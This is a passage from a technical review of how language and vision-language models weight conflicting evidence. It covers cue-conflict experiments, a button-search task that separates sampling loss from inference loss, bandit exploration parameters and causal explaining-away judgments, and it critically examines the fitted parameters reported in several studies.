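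Coin tosses are a favorable case because two numbers, the counts of heads and tails, summarize all the evidence in the record. A memory such as "the user usually prefers morning meetings" includes no count, so even a model that reasons carefully cannot tell whether the memory is based on three meetings or three hundred.

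## Measuring how conflicting sources are weighted

An agent may get conflicting information about one quantity from two sources at once, such as a chart and its caption. Perception researchers use the cue-conflict method to measure how much an agent relies on each source. Three recent studies apply this method, or something close to it, to AI models that take both images and text.

### Ideal weights

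Suppose an agent estimates the length of a rod from a photograph and from a written description. With the photograph alone, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm, and with the description alone, 4 cm. Neither source is biased, and the errors are independent. If the agent gives the photograph a weight of w and the description 1 − w, the variance of its combined error is

w² × 2² + (1 − w)² × 4²

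This is smallest when each weight is proportional to one divided by the variance of that source:

ideal weight on the photograph = (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 0.8

The description gets the remaining weight of 0.2, and the combined error has a standard deviation of √3.2, or about 1.79 cm. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* derives the same weights from Bayes' rule, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed and that the agent initially considers every value equally likely.

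When both sources give the same length, the average answer is the same whatever the weights are, so the experimenter makes them disagree slightly. If the photograph shows 50 cm and the description says 56 cm, the ideal agent answers 51.2 cm on average. An agent that answers 53 cm on average gives the photograph a weight of

(53 − 56) / (50 − 56) = 0.5

A tester cannot infer this weight from accuracy alone. Weights of 0.6 and 1 both produce a standard deviation of exactly 2 cm, although an agent with a weight of 0.6 relies too much on the description and one with a weight of 1 ignores it.

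### Sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall, which they saw on a display and felt through force-feedback devices on the finger and thumb. The researchers first measured each person's just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference they could reliably detect, for each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the height by touch, and by sight it ranged from 4% for a clear image to 20% for the noisiest of four images. These figures imply an ideal weight on sight that falls from about 0.82 to 0.15 as the noise increases. The researchers then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, which nobody noticed, and the weights they measured were close to the ideal ones. Ernst and Banks warn that people may discount one source if the conflict is large. *Learning new perceptual skills* follows the usual advice of setting the conflict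 at 1.5 times the just-noticeable difference.

Scarfe (2022) points out in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* that an agent can give the same average answers as the ideal one by switching between sources instead of combining them. In the rod example, it would use the photograph on 80% of trials and the description on the rest. Its answers would be more scattered, though, with a standard deviation of 2.53 cm even when the sources agree, compared with 1.79 cm for the ideal agent. An agent that always uses the better source is harder to tell from the ideal one, because its standard deviation would be 2 cm. In Scarfe's simulations, an experiment with four people, 150 trials per condition and the same ratio of errors as in the rod example succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

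Bias in a single source can also distort the measured weight. Suppose the agent underestimates every length in a photograph by 1.5 cm but otherwise combines the sources ideally. When the photograph shows 50 cm and the description says 56 cm, it answers 50 cm on average, as if it had ignored the description. Using conflicts in both directions corrects for this bias. With a description of 44 cm, the agent answers 47.6 cm on average. Changing the description by 12 cm therefore moves the answer by 2.4 cm, which gives the correct weight of 2.4/12 = 0.2 for the description.

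People do not always weight sources as an ideal reasoner would. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019, *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*) asked 36 people to locate signals they could both see and hear. Combining the senses reduced the variance of their answers as much as ideal weighting would, but they gave sight significantly more weight than it should have had. An AI model that gives one source too much weight may therefore be making an error that people also make.

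### Accurate models that combine sources poorly

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on four estimation tasks: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, the distance between the ends of a path, and the duration of a conversation. The models received text, an image or both in every task except the duration task.

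Three kinds of observer were fitted to the answers. The linear observer's estimate is a multiple of the true value plus a constant. The fixed-prior observer averages the true value with a fixed expectation. The third is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. It moves its previous estimate part of the way toward each new value, and moves it further when that estimate is less certain.

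The linear and fixed-prior observers are hard to distinguish because a line with a slope of 0.7 and a constant of 0.15 is also an average that gives 30% of the weight to an expectation of 0.5. Ma and colleagues therefore check whether the weight on the expectation changes as it should when they change the task, since a good fit alone doesn't prove Bayesian behavior. They made five changes, such as blurring the image or telling the model that the data are noisy, each of which should make a Bayesian observer rely more on its expectation. For each change, a model scores +1 if its fitted weight on the expectation rises or stays the same, −1 if it falls, and 0 if the model almost ignores the stimulus. The total over three tasks can range from −15 to 15.

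GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 and Llama-4 Maverick 10.9, while the other seven models scored between 0.7 and 6.8. If coin tosses had determined the fifteen signs, the total would be between −7 and 7 about 96% of the time, so those seven scores are weak evidence of Bayesian behavior.

GPT-5 Mini had the highest score and was among the most accurate models, but it combined its sources poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. The ideal weight on the image is therefore about 0.25%, but the image still noticeably affected its answers. A model can thus shift in the right direction when conditions change and still give a poor source far too much weight.

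Llama-4 Maverick had a lower error than the ideal combination. This is possible because that ideal is only the best weighted average of the model's single-source answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that Llama combines the sources in a more complex way, and a flexible nonlinear model predicted its combined answers better than a weighted average did. The text may also help Llama read the image. The ideal weights would then be wrong, because Llama's errors with the image alone would be larger than its errors in reading the image alongside the text.

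The ideal weights also depend on whether the errors are independent. In the rod example, if the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight on the photograph rises from 0.8 to exactly 1. An agent that ignores the description would then be ideal, but a researcher who assumed independence would call it defective. Correlated errors are plausible when one network reads both sources, since it may pull both estimates toward the same familiar values. Ma and colleagues computed one version of the ideal that corrects for bias and correlation. Their other version measures reliability only by the variance of the answers, so a model that always gives the same answer would look perfectly reliable.

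### A marker and a sentence

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six open-weight models to locate a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. An image showed the marker at one of six levels of blur and noise, and a sentence gave its position at one of six levels of precision, from an exact value to a range half as long as the line. Xie and Alanwar measured the errors for each source in 200 trials per level. They then ran 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations of image and sentence levels, making the sources either agree or differ by 0.05 or 0.10 in either direction.

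This produced 36 actual and 36 ideal image weights for each model. The slope of the actual weights against the ideal ones is 1 if a model adjusts to reliability as much as it should and 0 if it doesn't adjust at all. The table shows this slope for two versions of the ideal:

| Model | Ideal for normal errors | Ideal for a stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
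| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Both columns use the same model answers and differ only in what they assume about the sentence. Inverse-variance weights are ideal for normally distributed errors, but "between 0.4 and 0.6" means that the position can be anywhere in that range and not outside it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks almost perfect under the wrong assumption of normal errors, but under the better one it adjusts only about two thirds as much as it should.

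The two ideals can give the image different weights. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the model's readings of the image have a standard deviation of 0.02. The rule for normal errors gives the image a weight of 0.89 wherever the marker appears. If the model reads 0.55 from the image, the range barely changes the best estimate, which is still 0.55, equivalent to an image weight of 0.99. If it reads 0.65, the rule for normal errors gives 0.63, which is outside the range, while the best estimate is 0.59, equivalent to a weight of 0.62. No single weight therefore describes the ideal reasoner. The image value was outside the stated range on 39% of the conflict trials.

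An average weight can also hide what a model does on individual trials. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range. Xie and Alanwar note that an image weight of 0.3 often means that the model copied the midpoint on most trials and read the image on the others. Such a model is switching between sources, like the agent in Scarfe's argument.

With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70. Xie and Alanwar regard this as too much, but that is debatable. The ideal weight is near zero because the model makes almost no errors when it has only an exact sentence to copy. But on the conflict trials, the sentence disagreed with a clear image by at least half the distance between two tick marks. If the model can detect this, it has evidence against the sentence that it lacked on the single-source trials. Ernst and Banks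 avoided this problem by using conflicts that nobody noticed.

The prompt also affected the results. When Xie and Alanwar retested five of the models without the instruction to combine the sources, the slope against the stated-range ideal rose by at least 0.15 for three of them.

In another experiment, the researchers recolored objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for example, and asked models for the color either with or without naming the object. They planned to use a Bayesian benchmark that predicted each model's answers to the question with the name by combining its prior belief about the object's color with its answers to the question without the name. They first checked the benchmark on objects with no usual color, such as cars, where the prior should make no difference, but the predicted probabilities were off by up to 0.32. They dropped the benchmark and reported only the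 difference between the answers to the two questions. On clean images, naming an object with a usual color made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to give the color shown.

### Strong evidence and biased weights

Many questions have no numerical answer to average. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used 2,765 questions for which a passage and an image support different answers. For example, the passage describes a gray sky and the photograph shows a blue one. They measured the log odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer with the question alone, with each source alone, and with both. Subtracting the question-only log odds from the log odds with one source gives the evidence from that source. A calibrated observer simply adds the evidence from both sources to the starting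 log odds. To allow for systematic bias, Barua and colleagues then gave each kind of evidence its own weight:

log odds with both = starting log odds + t × text evidence + v × image evidence

This is the cage model with two evidence coefficients and the prior coefficient fixed at 1. Neither answer counts as correct, so weights of 1 show only that a model is consistent.

Barua and colleagues blurred the images and randomly replaced words in the passages. They fitted the weights to conditions with at most one source degraded, then predicted the answers to new questions with both degraded. For four small open-weight models, the weighted version explained 69% to 86% of the variance, compared with 48% to 72% for the calibrated observer and 45% to 61% for a rule of following the more confident source. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other added at most 0.1 percentage points, which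 supports the assumption that the models treat the sources as independent.

The weights also predicted answers under two new kinds of degradation, blacked-out pixels and passages with weaker support, about as well as weights fitted to those conditions. They were less stable across kinds of question. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text 1.06 times the weight of images for questions about scanned documents and 1.45 times for questions about everyday photographs.

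Separate measures of evidence and weight can explain why a model follows the text. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted weights and the average evidence from undegraded sources give the following:

| | Scanned documents | Real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting log odds | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Text evidence | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Image evidence | −3.03 | −1.65 |
| Weight on text | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Weight on images | 0.82 | 0.71 |
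| Probability of the text answer, calibrated observer | 82% | 95% |
| Probability of the text answer, fitted weights | 51% | 73% |

The model gives images more weight in both cases, but it still tends to choose the text answer for real-world scenes because the image evidence there is much weaker. Other researchers had described language models as having a "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues argue that models favor text largely because it provides stronger evidence, since their passages state the answer outright while the model has to interpret the image.

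All of these models' weights are below 1, which suggests that they underuse both sources, but this may partly be an artifact. A model may get different evidence from an image alone than from the same image with a passage, and random differences of this kind pull the fitted weights toward zero. When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages over many questions, which smooths out such differences, the image weight for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on everyday photographs rose from 0.59 to 0.84. For Gemma3-4B on real-world scenes, the ratio of text weight to image weight fell from 1.27 to 0.95, so the direction of its bias is uncertain. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weight images more heavily than text under both methods.

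The log odds are approximate, because Barua and colleagues average the log probability of each answer over its tokens. When the models instead wrote out their reasoning and chose one of the two answers, their choices agreed with the sign of the log odds 75% to 82% of the time, excluding choices that changed with the order of the options.

### Sources that agreed throughout training

A conflict can also show that an agent ignores a source completely. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a system that controls a simulated robot using camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, the arrangement of the objects always matched the instruction, so the system could succeed without reading it. It still succeeded on 97% to 100% of trials when the instruction was gibberish. When they gave it the instruction for another task possible in the same scene, it did that task on at most 1% of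 trials and nearly always did the scene's usual task instead. In a different set, where ten tasks shared one scene, it followed the swapped instruction 97% of the time.

Ordinary success rates would not reveal this misgeneralization, because the instruction and the arrangement never disagree in ordinary trials. A second system, π0.5, reacted differently to the same conflict, completing the instructed task on 28% of trials, the usual task on 30%, and neither on 42%. An average weight would make it look evenly balanced, even though it often failed at both tasks.

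Xie and Alanwar then tried to produce the same neglect of instructions through training. They took the tasks that shared one scene and trained a new copy of the system with a colored square in every image that identified the task. This copy still followed a conflicting instruction on 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a copy trained without the square, so a reliable visual cue was not enough to make the system ignore instructions. They attribute this to the underlying model's existing ability to use instructions, which fitted the training data well enough that the system never learned to use the square.

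## Separating the search for evidence from its use

In most of the tasks so far, the experimenter chose what evidence the agent would see. An agent that has to find its own evidence can fail by looking in the wrong places or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it finds, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

Suppose there are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent gets two presses and then has to name the unusual button. A red result makes the pressed button 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be the unusual one, relative to each of the others, and a green result makes it 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. The best plan is to press any button, press it again if it shows red, and try another if it shows green. An agent that does this and then names the most probable button is right 44% of the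 time.

Two hypothetical agents depart from this plan only when the first press shows red. The restless agent then presses a different button but draws the right conclusion from the results. The stubborn agent correctly presses the same button again but names that button even if the second press shows green. Both are right exactly 40% of the time.

To separate the two defects, the researcher keeps each agent's presses and replaces its final answer with the ideal one:

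sampling loss = ideal success rate − success rate with the agent's presses and ideal answers

inference loss = success rate with the agent's presses and ideal answers − agent's own success rate

The restless agent has a sampling loss of 4 points and no inference loss, and the stubborn agent has the reverse. If someone else starts choosing the evidence, the restless agent makes no mistakes, but the stubborn agent still makes them.

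The separation is imperfect because better sampling can make an agent's inference look worse. An agent that answers at random is right 25% of the time whatever it presses, so its inference loss is 19 points with ideal presses but 15 with the restless agent's.

### The button task

Guiomar and colleagues used a longer version of this game, with 2 to 15 presses. In each round, each button is visible with a probability of one half, and at least one always is. An agent that follows the evidence will move to its second favorite button when its favorite disappears, which helps to distinguish it from an agent that merely repeats itself. Presses earn no points, and the final answer earns 100 points if it is right and −100 if it is wrong.

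The researchers found the ideal strategy by dynamic programming over up to 490,314 possible combinations of results. The best strategy is to press the visible button most likely to be the unusual one, then name the most probable button at the end. This simple rule succeeds 41.7% of the time with 2 presses and 83.4% with 15, or 67.8% on average. With a weaker bias toward red or fewer hidden buttons, it can fall short of the best strategy, though by less than a quarter of a percentage point in the cases they checked.

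Forty-six people completed 100 games each. The researchers also tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort, with at least 1,400 games per condition. Losses are in percentage points:

| Agent | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
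| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Average of eight models, low effort | 8.0 | 13.9 | 46% |
| Average of eight models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

At high effort, the language models did about as well as people, but they lost most of their points in the search, while people searched almost ideally and lost most of theirs in the final answer. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort (2.8 points). These systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

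Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. Comparing these in points exaggerates the contrast, because poor sampling can't lower the score as much as poor inference. When Guiomar and colleagues altered a simulation of the ideal agent so that its presses responded less to the evidence, it lost 7 points. When they made its final answers less responsive, it lost 39. The contrast is smaller in proportional terms, with reasoning removing almost four fifths of the models' inference loss and a little over a third of their sampling loss. The remaining 5.1 points of sampling loss are also more serious than they look, since an agent that hardly uses the evidence in its search loses only about 7.

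Part of people's advantage in sampling may come from the interface, which did not let them press hidden buttons. The language models could try to press them, but learned nothing in the rounds when they did. Even among valid presses, though, people followed the ideal rule more closely than the language models. Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap either. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning per press, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

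The written reasoning from one 15-press game shows how inference improved. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b ignored most of the record, writing only that button C had shown red twice before naming C. At high effort, it listed all the results, found that A had shown red in 3 of 4 presses and C in 5 of 7, and correctly named A. Bayes' rule also favors A, with a probability of 44% against 29% for C.

However, comparing shares of red is the wrong rule. It ranks a button with one red in one press above a button with nine reds in ten presses, although the second is about 22 times as likely to be the unusual one. One game is not enough to tell how often the model uses this rule. If it does so regularly, its good inference score is partly a case of misgeneralization, which would show up in games where some buttons are pressed far more often than others.

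### Memory, sharpness, bias and inertia

The two losses show where an agent goes wrong. To describe how, Guiomar and colleagues fitted one model to every agent. The model's memory adds up the evidence for each button in log odds, but it can give early and late results different weights. Two softmax rules then turn this memory into choices, using the following scores:

score for pressing a button = gain × share of the game played × memory + bias + inertia (if pressed last) − penalty (if hidden)

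score for naming a button = sharpness × memory + bias

The memory parameter is zero if all results count equally, positive if older results count less, and negative if the earliest results count more. With perfect memory and no bias, a sharpness of 1 means the agent names each button as often as that button is likely to be right. Higher values bring it closer to always naming the most probable button. The bias is a preference for particular buttons regardless of the evidence. The table gives its spread, the difference in bias between the most and least favored buttons.

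| Parameter | Ideal in principle | Fitted to the ideal agent | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0 | −0.004 | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.005 |
| Sampling gain | Unlimited | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Final sharpness | Unlimited | 10.5 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Bias spread | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Inertia | 0 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 1.45 | 0.05 |

Leaving memory and bias aside, suppose one button has a 60% chance of being the unusual one and the others have 20%, 10% and 10%. The ideal agent would always name the most likely button. With these sharpness values, people would name it 80% of the time, and GPT-5 would name it 87% of the time at high effort and 48% at low effort.

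People's sharpness is within the range of the eight models at high effort (1.6 to 2.1), yet people lost twice as many points in inference. Memory is a likely reason. People's memory value of 0.08 means that a result from ten presses ago counts for less than half as much as the latest one, while the high-effort models weighted all results almost equally and could reread the record in their prompt. People had a higher sampling gain, at 1.7, compared with no more than 0.8 for any of these models.

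Inertia is harder to interpret. The ideal agent has no habit of repeating itself, but its fitted inertia is 0.65. This is probably because the fitted model assumes that the influence of evidence on presses grows gradually over a game, while the ideal agent follows the evidence from the second press on. Early in a long game, the agent therefore returns to a button that has just shown red more often than the model predicts, and the inertia term makes up some of the difference. The fit also did not allow values below 0.05, and several language models ended up at that limit. An inertia near zero is therefore ideal in principle but far from the ideal agent's fitted value, and it would be wrong to treat distance from either zero or 0.65 as a defect.

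The study also tested Centaur, a pair of Llama models that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Both performed near chance, with sharpness below 0.1, so training on human choices did not make them search the way people do.

### Checks on the fit

Parameter recovery worked for Guiomar and colleagues, except for memory in agents that choose almost at random, because memory hardly affects those agents' choices and is therefore hard to estimate from them. For all 38 agents (36 language-model conditions, people as a group, and the ideal agent), the model also predicted games left out of the fitting better than a baseline that used only how often the agent chose each button.

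That baseline is easy to beat. The average gain in log likelihood per game was 6.5 for people and 6.2 for the smaller Centaur, whose final answers hardly used the evidence. Much of the gain must therefore come from other parts of the fitted model, such as the penalty for hidden buttons. A better test compares where simulated and real agents lose points. Across agents, their losses correlated at 0.95 for inference and 0.75 for sampling, so the fitted model describes the search less well than the final answer.

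For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the fit seems to be wrong. Its memory value of −2.3 means that the second result counts a tenth as much as the first, and later ones count for almost nothing. An agent with this memory value and the fitted sharpness of 0.25 would name the right button about 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, but gpt-oss-20b did so in 46% of its games. The published values are averages over three fits, so perhaps none of the individual fits is this far off. Still, the system clearly used more of the evidence than an agent with these values would.

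### Evidence from activations

The only evidence about what happens inside a network also comes from gpt-oss-20b. Guiomar and colleagues recorded its internal activity at the end of its reasoning in each round, over 50 games per effort level. A linear readout of this activity predicted the system's choices well (R² above 0.8), but a readout trained at one effort level failed at the other.

They then followed a single game in which the evidence favored C until about round 11 and A after that. For each round, they found the button whose typical activity pattern was closest to the activity in that round. At high effort, the activity moved away from C in round 12, passed close to the pattern for B, and settled near A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near C throughout. The fitted memories predict both the move to A at high effort and the lack of one at low effort.

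The evidence comes from one game and one network, and the researchers say that it is correlational. They did not alter the activity to see whether the choices would change. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The system settles on a button at the end of its reasoning, so the activity may reflect the coming choice and not a running belief. The paper's appendix prints a game, apparently the same one, in which B was the only visible button in round 13, which would account for the detour. The prediction for low effort comes from the fit that cannot explain the system's success rate.

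### When the search also earns rewards

In the button task, agents can search without worrying about what a press costs them. In a bandit task, each choice earns a reward and also provides information, so an agent that tries something new may give up a reward to do it. Researchers distinguish random exploration, which is choosing unpredictably, from directed exploration, which is choosing an option because its value is uncertain. An agent may also repeat its last choice whatever the rewards, which is called perseveration. The model of Zhang and colleagues has a parameter for each:

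score of an option = inverse temperature × (estimated reward + φ × uncertainty + ρ if chosen last time)

A higher inverse temperature means less random choice. A higher φ, the uncertainty bonus, means more directed exploration, and a higher ρ, the repetition bonus, means more perseveration. The estimates and their uncertainty come from a Kalman filter. (The recovery test described earlier supports the procedure for values like people's.)

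In the simpler of the two tasks, an agent plays two slot machines for ten rounds. Each machine's average reward comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The human data come from 45 people who played 20 games each, and each version of a language model played 300 games. Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up compared with always playing the better machine:

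| Agent | Inverse temperature | Uncertainty bonus | Repetition bonus | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 16.6 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 11.9 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 19.7 |
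| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 15.7 |

When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 has practically the same regret as people, but its uncertainty bonus has the opposite sign. Conversely, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on has almost the same inverse temperature and uncertainty bonus as people, but its regret is nearly 40% higher.

Very different strategies have similar regret here, so regret reveals little about which one an agent uses. If we ignore the noise in individual rewards, an agent that tries both machines once and keeps the better one has an expected regret of 11.3, while an agent that tries the second machine only if the first one loses points has an expected regret of 13.9. The difference is less than a quarter of the regret from one wrong choice.

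Zhang and colleagues compare the AI systems' parameters with people's and give no ideal values, but a rough benchmark can be calculated for the second round. Suppose an agent has played one machine once and plans to try the other once, then stay with whichever looks better. The trial is worthwhile if the agent's estimate for the first machine is below about 8 points. The fitted parameters imply a similar threshold for each agent, the estimate at which it is equally likely to stay or switch. This threshold is about 6 points for people, 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, −2 for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly and 16 for DeepSeek-V3 thinking aloud. Thinking aloud therefore took DeepSeek-V3 from too little directed exploration to too much.

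Thinking raised the uncertainty bonus in all five systems that the researchers tested with and without it, but it also raised regret in three of them. The researchers conclude that thinking makes exploration more like people's. This is roughly true of the uncertainty bonus, with some overshooting, but thinking often didn't improve the results in such a short game.

### Four drifting machines

In the harder task, described earlier, the average rewards of the four machines drift around 50. Regret now counts the rewards actually paid over all 300 rounds:

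| Agent | Inverse temperature | Uncertainty bonus | Repetition bonus | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.17 | 0.88 | 5.45 | 1,509 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.14 | −2.46 | −2.01 | 1,532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.10 | −4.19 | 4.64 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.11 | −2.93 | −2.06 | 1,551 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct answer | 0.09 | −7.98 | 6.56 | 3,599 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.06 | −9.98 | −2.49 | 2,308 |

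People, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on have nearly equal regret, with standard errors of 125 to 247, but their parameters differ greatly. People have positive bonuses for uncertainty and for repeating a choice, while both language models have negative ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even thinking models fail to explore in a directed way in this task.

The last row casts doubt on this reading. Upper confidence bound is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated reward of options it has tried less often, so it uses directed exploration by design. Yet its fitted uncertainty bonus is the most negative in the table. This is probably because the algorithm assumes that average rewards are fixed, so it treats its estimate for a machine as nearly certain after many tries. The fitted model assumes that the agent knows about the drift, so it treats any machine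 the agent has neglected for a while as uncertain again. Under that assumption, the algorithm appears to avoid uncertainty.

The language models may have made the same assumption. Their prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not say that the averages drift. Like the algorithm, they chose the machine with the best record most often around round 50, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that both treated the rewards as fixed at first. If so, the negative bonuses partly reflect a wrong belief about the machines, like that of the forager with the wrong rates. Telling the language models about the drift would be an easy way to test this. Defending the fit as a projection doesn't help here, because the projection of a known explorer has the wrong sign.

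The human estimate is fragile too. If the model omits the repetition bonus, people's uncertainty bonus falls from 0.88 to 0.16, with a standard error of 0.15. The most recently chosen machine is also the least uncertain one, so a person who repeats choices out of habit seems to avoid uncertainty unless the model accounts for the habit separately.

The two tasks also differ in the sign of their rewards, which were often negative with two machines and nearly always positive with four. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that negative rewards make language models explore substantially more than equivalent positive ones do. This could explain some of the drop in directed exploration from the first task to the second. The paper also found that informative names for the options reduce exploration, which helps when the names fit the rewards but does serious harm when they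 don't. A fitted uncertainty bonus may therefore be specific to one way of presenting a task.

### Too much exploration or too little

Researchers disagree about the direction of language models' errors. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes them as often defaulting to short-sighted play that over-exploits known rewards, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested stuck to one of two equally good planets. Most of the basic models in the study by Zhang and colleagues explored too much, at least by one measure. They used a model in which an agent picks the option with the highest score:

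score of an option = average reward so far + random noise / (times tried + 1)^α

The exponent α is the exploration-reduction rate. At 0, the noise never shrinks. The ideal value is 0.5, because regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Below 0.5 the agent keeps exploring for too long, and above 0.5 it settles too early. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.288 without thinking and 0.391 with it. At these rates, after 24 tries of an option, the noise has fallen to 40% of its original size without thinking and 28% with it, compared with 20% in the ideal case. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had rates close to 0.

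The ideal rate of 0.5 concerns how regret grows in long games with fixed averages, so it may not be the best value over ten rounds. The rate also measures only noisy exploration. o3-mini's rate was above 0.5, which suggests too little exploration, but with high thinking its uncertainty bonus was more than twice people's in the two-machine task. An agent that deliberately tries each option and then settles on one would produce both results. The two views of language models can both be true, because a system that picks unpredictably among options may still neglect the ones it knows least about.

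### Near-optimal scores with a different way of learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three psychological tests to five language models and 360 people, 120 per test. One test, the Iowa Gambling Task, is a kind of bandit task in which the player draws from four decks of cards over 80 rounds. Two decks pay well but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run, and the other two pay less but have smaller penalties. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to two standard bandit algorithms.

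The researchers fitted a learning model in which the value of each deck changes after every round:

new value = A × old value + (if chosen) perceived outcome

Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, but it multiplies the old value, as the discount δ did for coin tosses, so a higher A means slower forgetting. All five language models had a higher A than people. In this equation a lower A gives more weight to recent outcomes, although Li and colleagues say that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did. The language models also chose more consistently than people and reacted more strongly to the size of outcomes, and all except GPT-4o were more averse to losses.

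These differences show that the language models and people learned differently, at least as this model describes them, but not that the language models learned ideally, because no setting of the model represents an ideal learner. Its values are running totals rather than averages. If A is 1, a deck that has given 1 point in each of twenty draws has a value of 20, and a deck that has given 5 points in its only draw has a value of 5.

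The loss aversion may be the most important finding for anyone who relies on the scores. The bad decks have the large penalties, so an agent that dislikes losses too much will still choose well in this task, but it would turn down good gambles elsewhere. The score also doesn't reflect preferences between the two good decks, which have equal expected returns. People drew from them about equally. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the one with rarer penalties, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the other. These preferences don't reduce expected winnings here, but they would if the deck an agent favored were slightly worse.

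## Reading causal judgments through fitted causal strengths

In everyday life, people often have to judge which of several causes produced an event. A cough can come from flu or asthma, so a doctor who learns that a coughing patient has asthma has less reason to suspect flu. Psychologists call this drop in the probability of the other cause "explaining away". Three linked studies from 2025 and 2026 compared people and language models on such judgments by fitting small causal models to their answers. Unlike the cage task, the task in these studies includes no stated probabilities, which changes what "ideal" can mean.

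### Two causes and one effect

Suppose two causes, C₁ and C₂, occur independently, and either can produce an effect, E. The usual rule for combining them is the leaky noisy-OR, a version of which is implicit in the theory of causal power that Cheng (1997) proposed in *From Covariation to Causation*:

probability of E = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ each equal 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strength m is the probability that a cause, when present, produces the effect by itself. The leak b is the probability that something outside the model produces the effect. The effect is absent only if every present cause and everything outside the model fail to produce it. These failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

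For example, let each cause be present half of the time, with strengths of 0.8 and a leak of 0.1. The effect then has a probability of 0.1 with neither cause, 0.82 with one and 0.964 with both. The four combinations of causes are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives

P(C₁ | E) = (0.82 + 0.964) / (0.1 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.964) ≈ 0.66

P(C₁ | E, C₂ present) = 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54

P(C₁ | E, C₂ absent) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

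The amount of explaining away is the difference between the last two figures, here 35 percentage points.

If nobody knows whether the effect occurred, C₁ has a probability of 0.5 whether or not C₂ is present. If the effect is known to be absent, C₁ has a probability of 0.17, again whether or not C₂ is present, because each cause that is present must have independently failed to produce the effect.

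### Eleven questions without numbers

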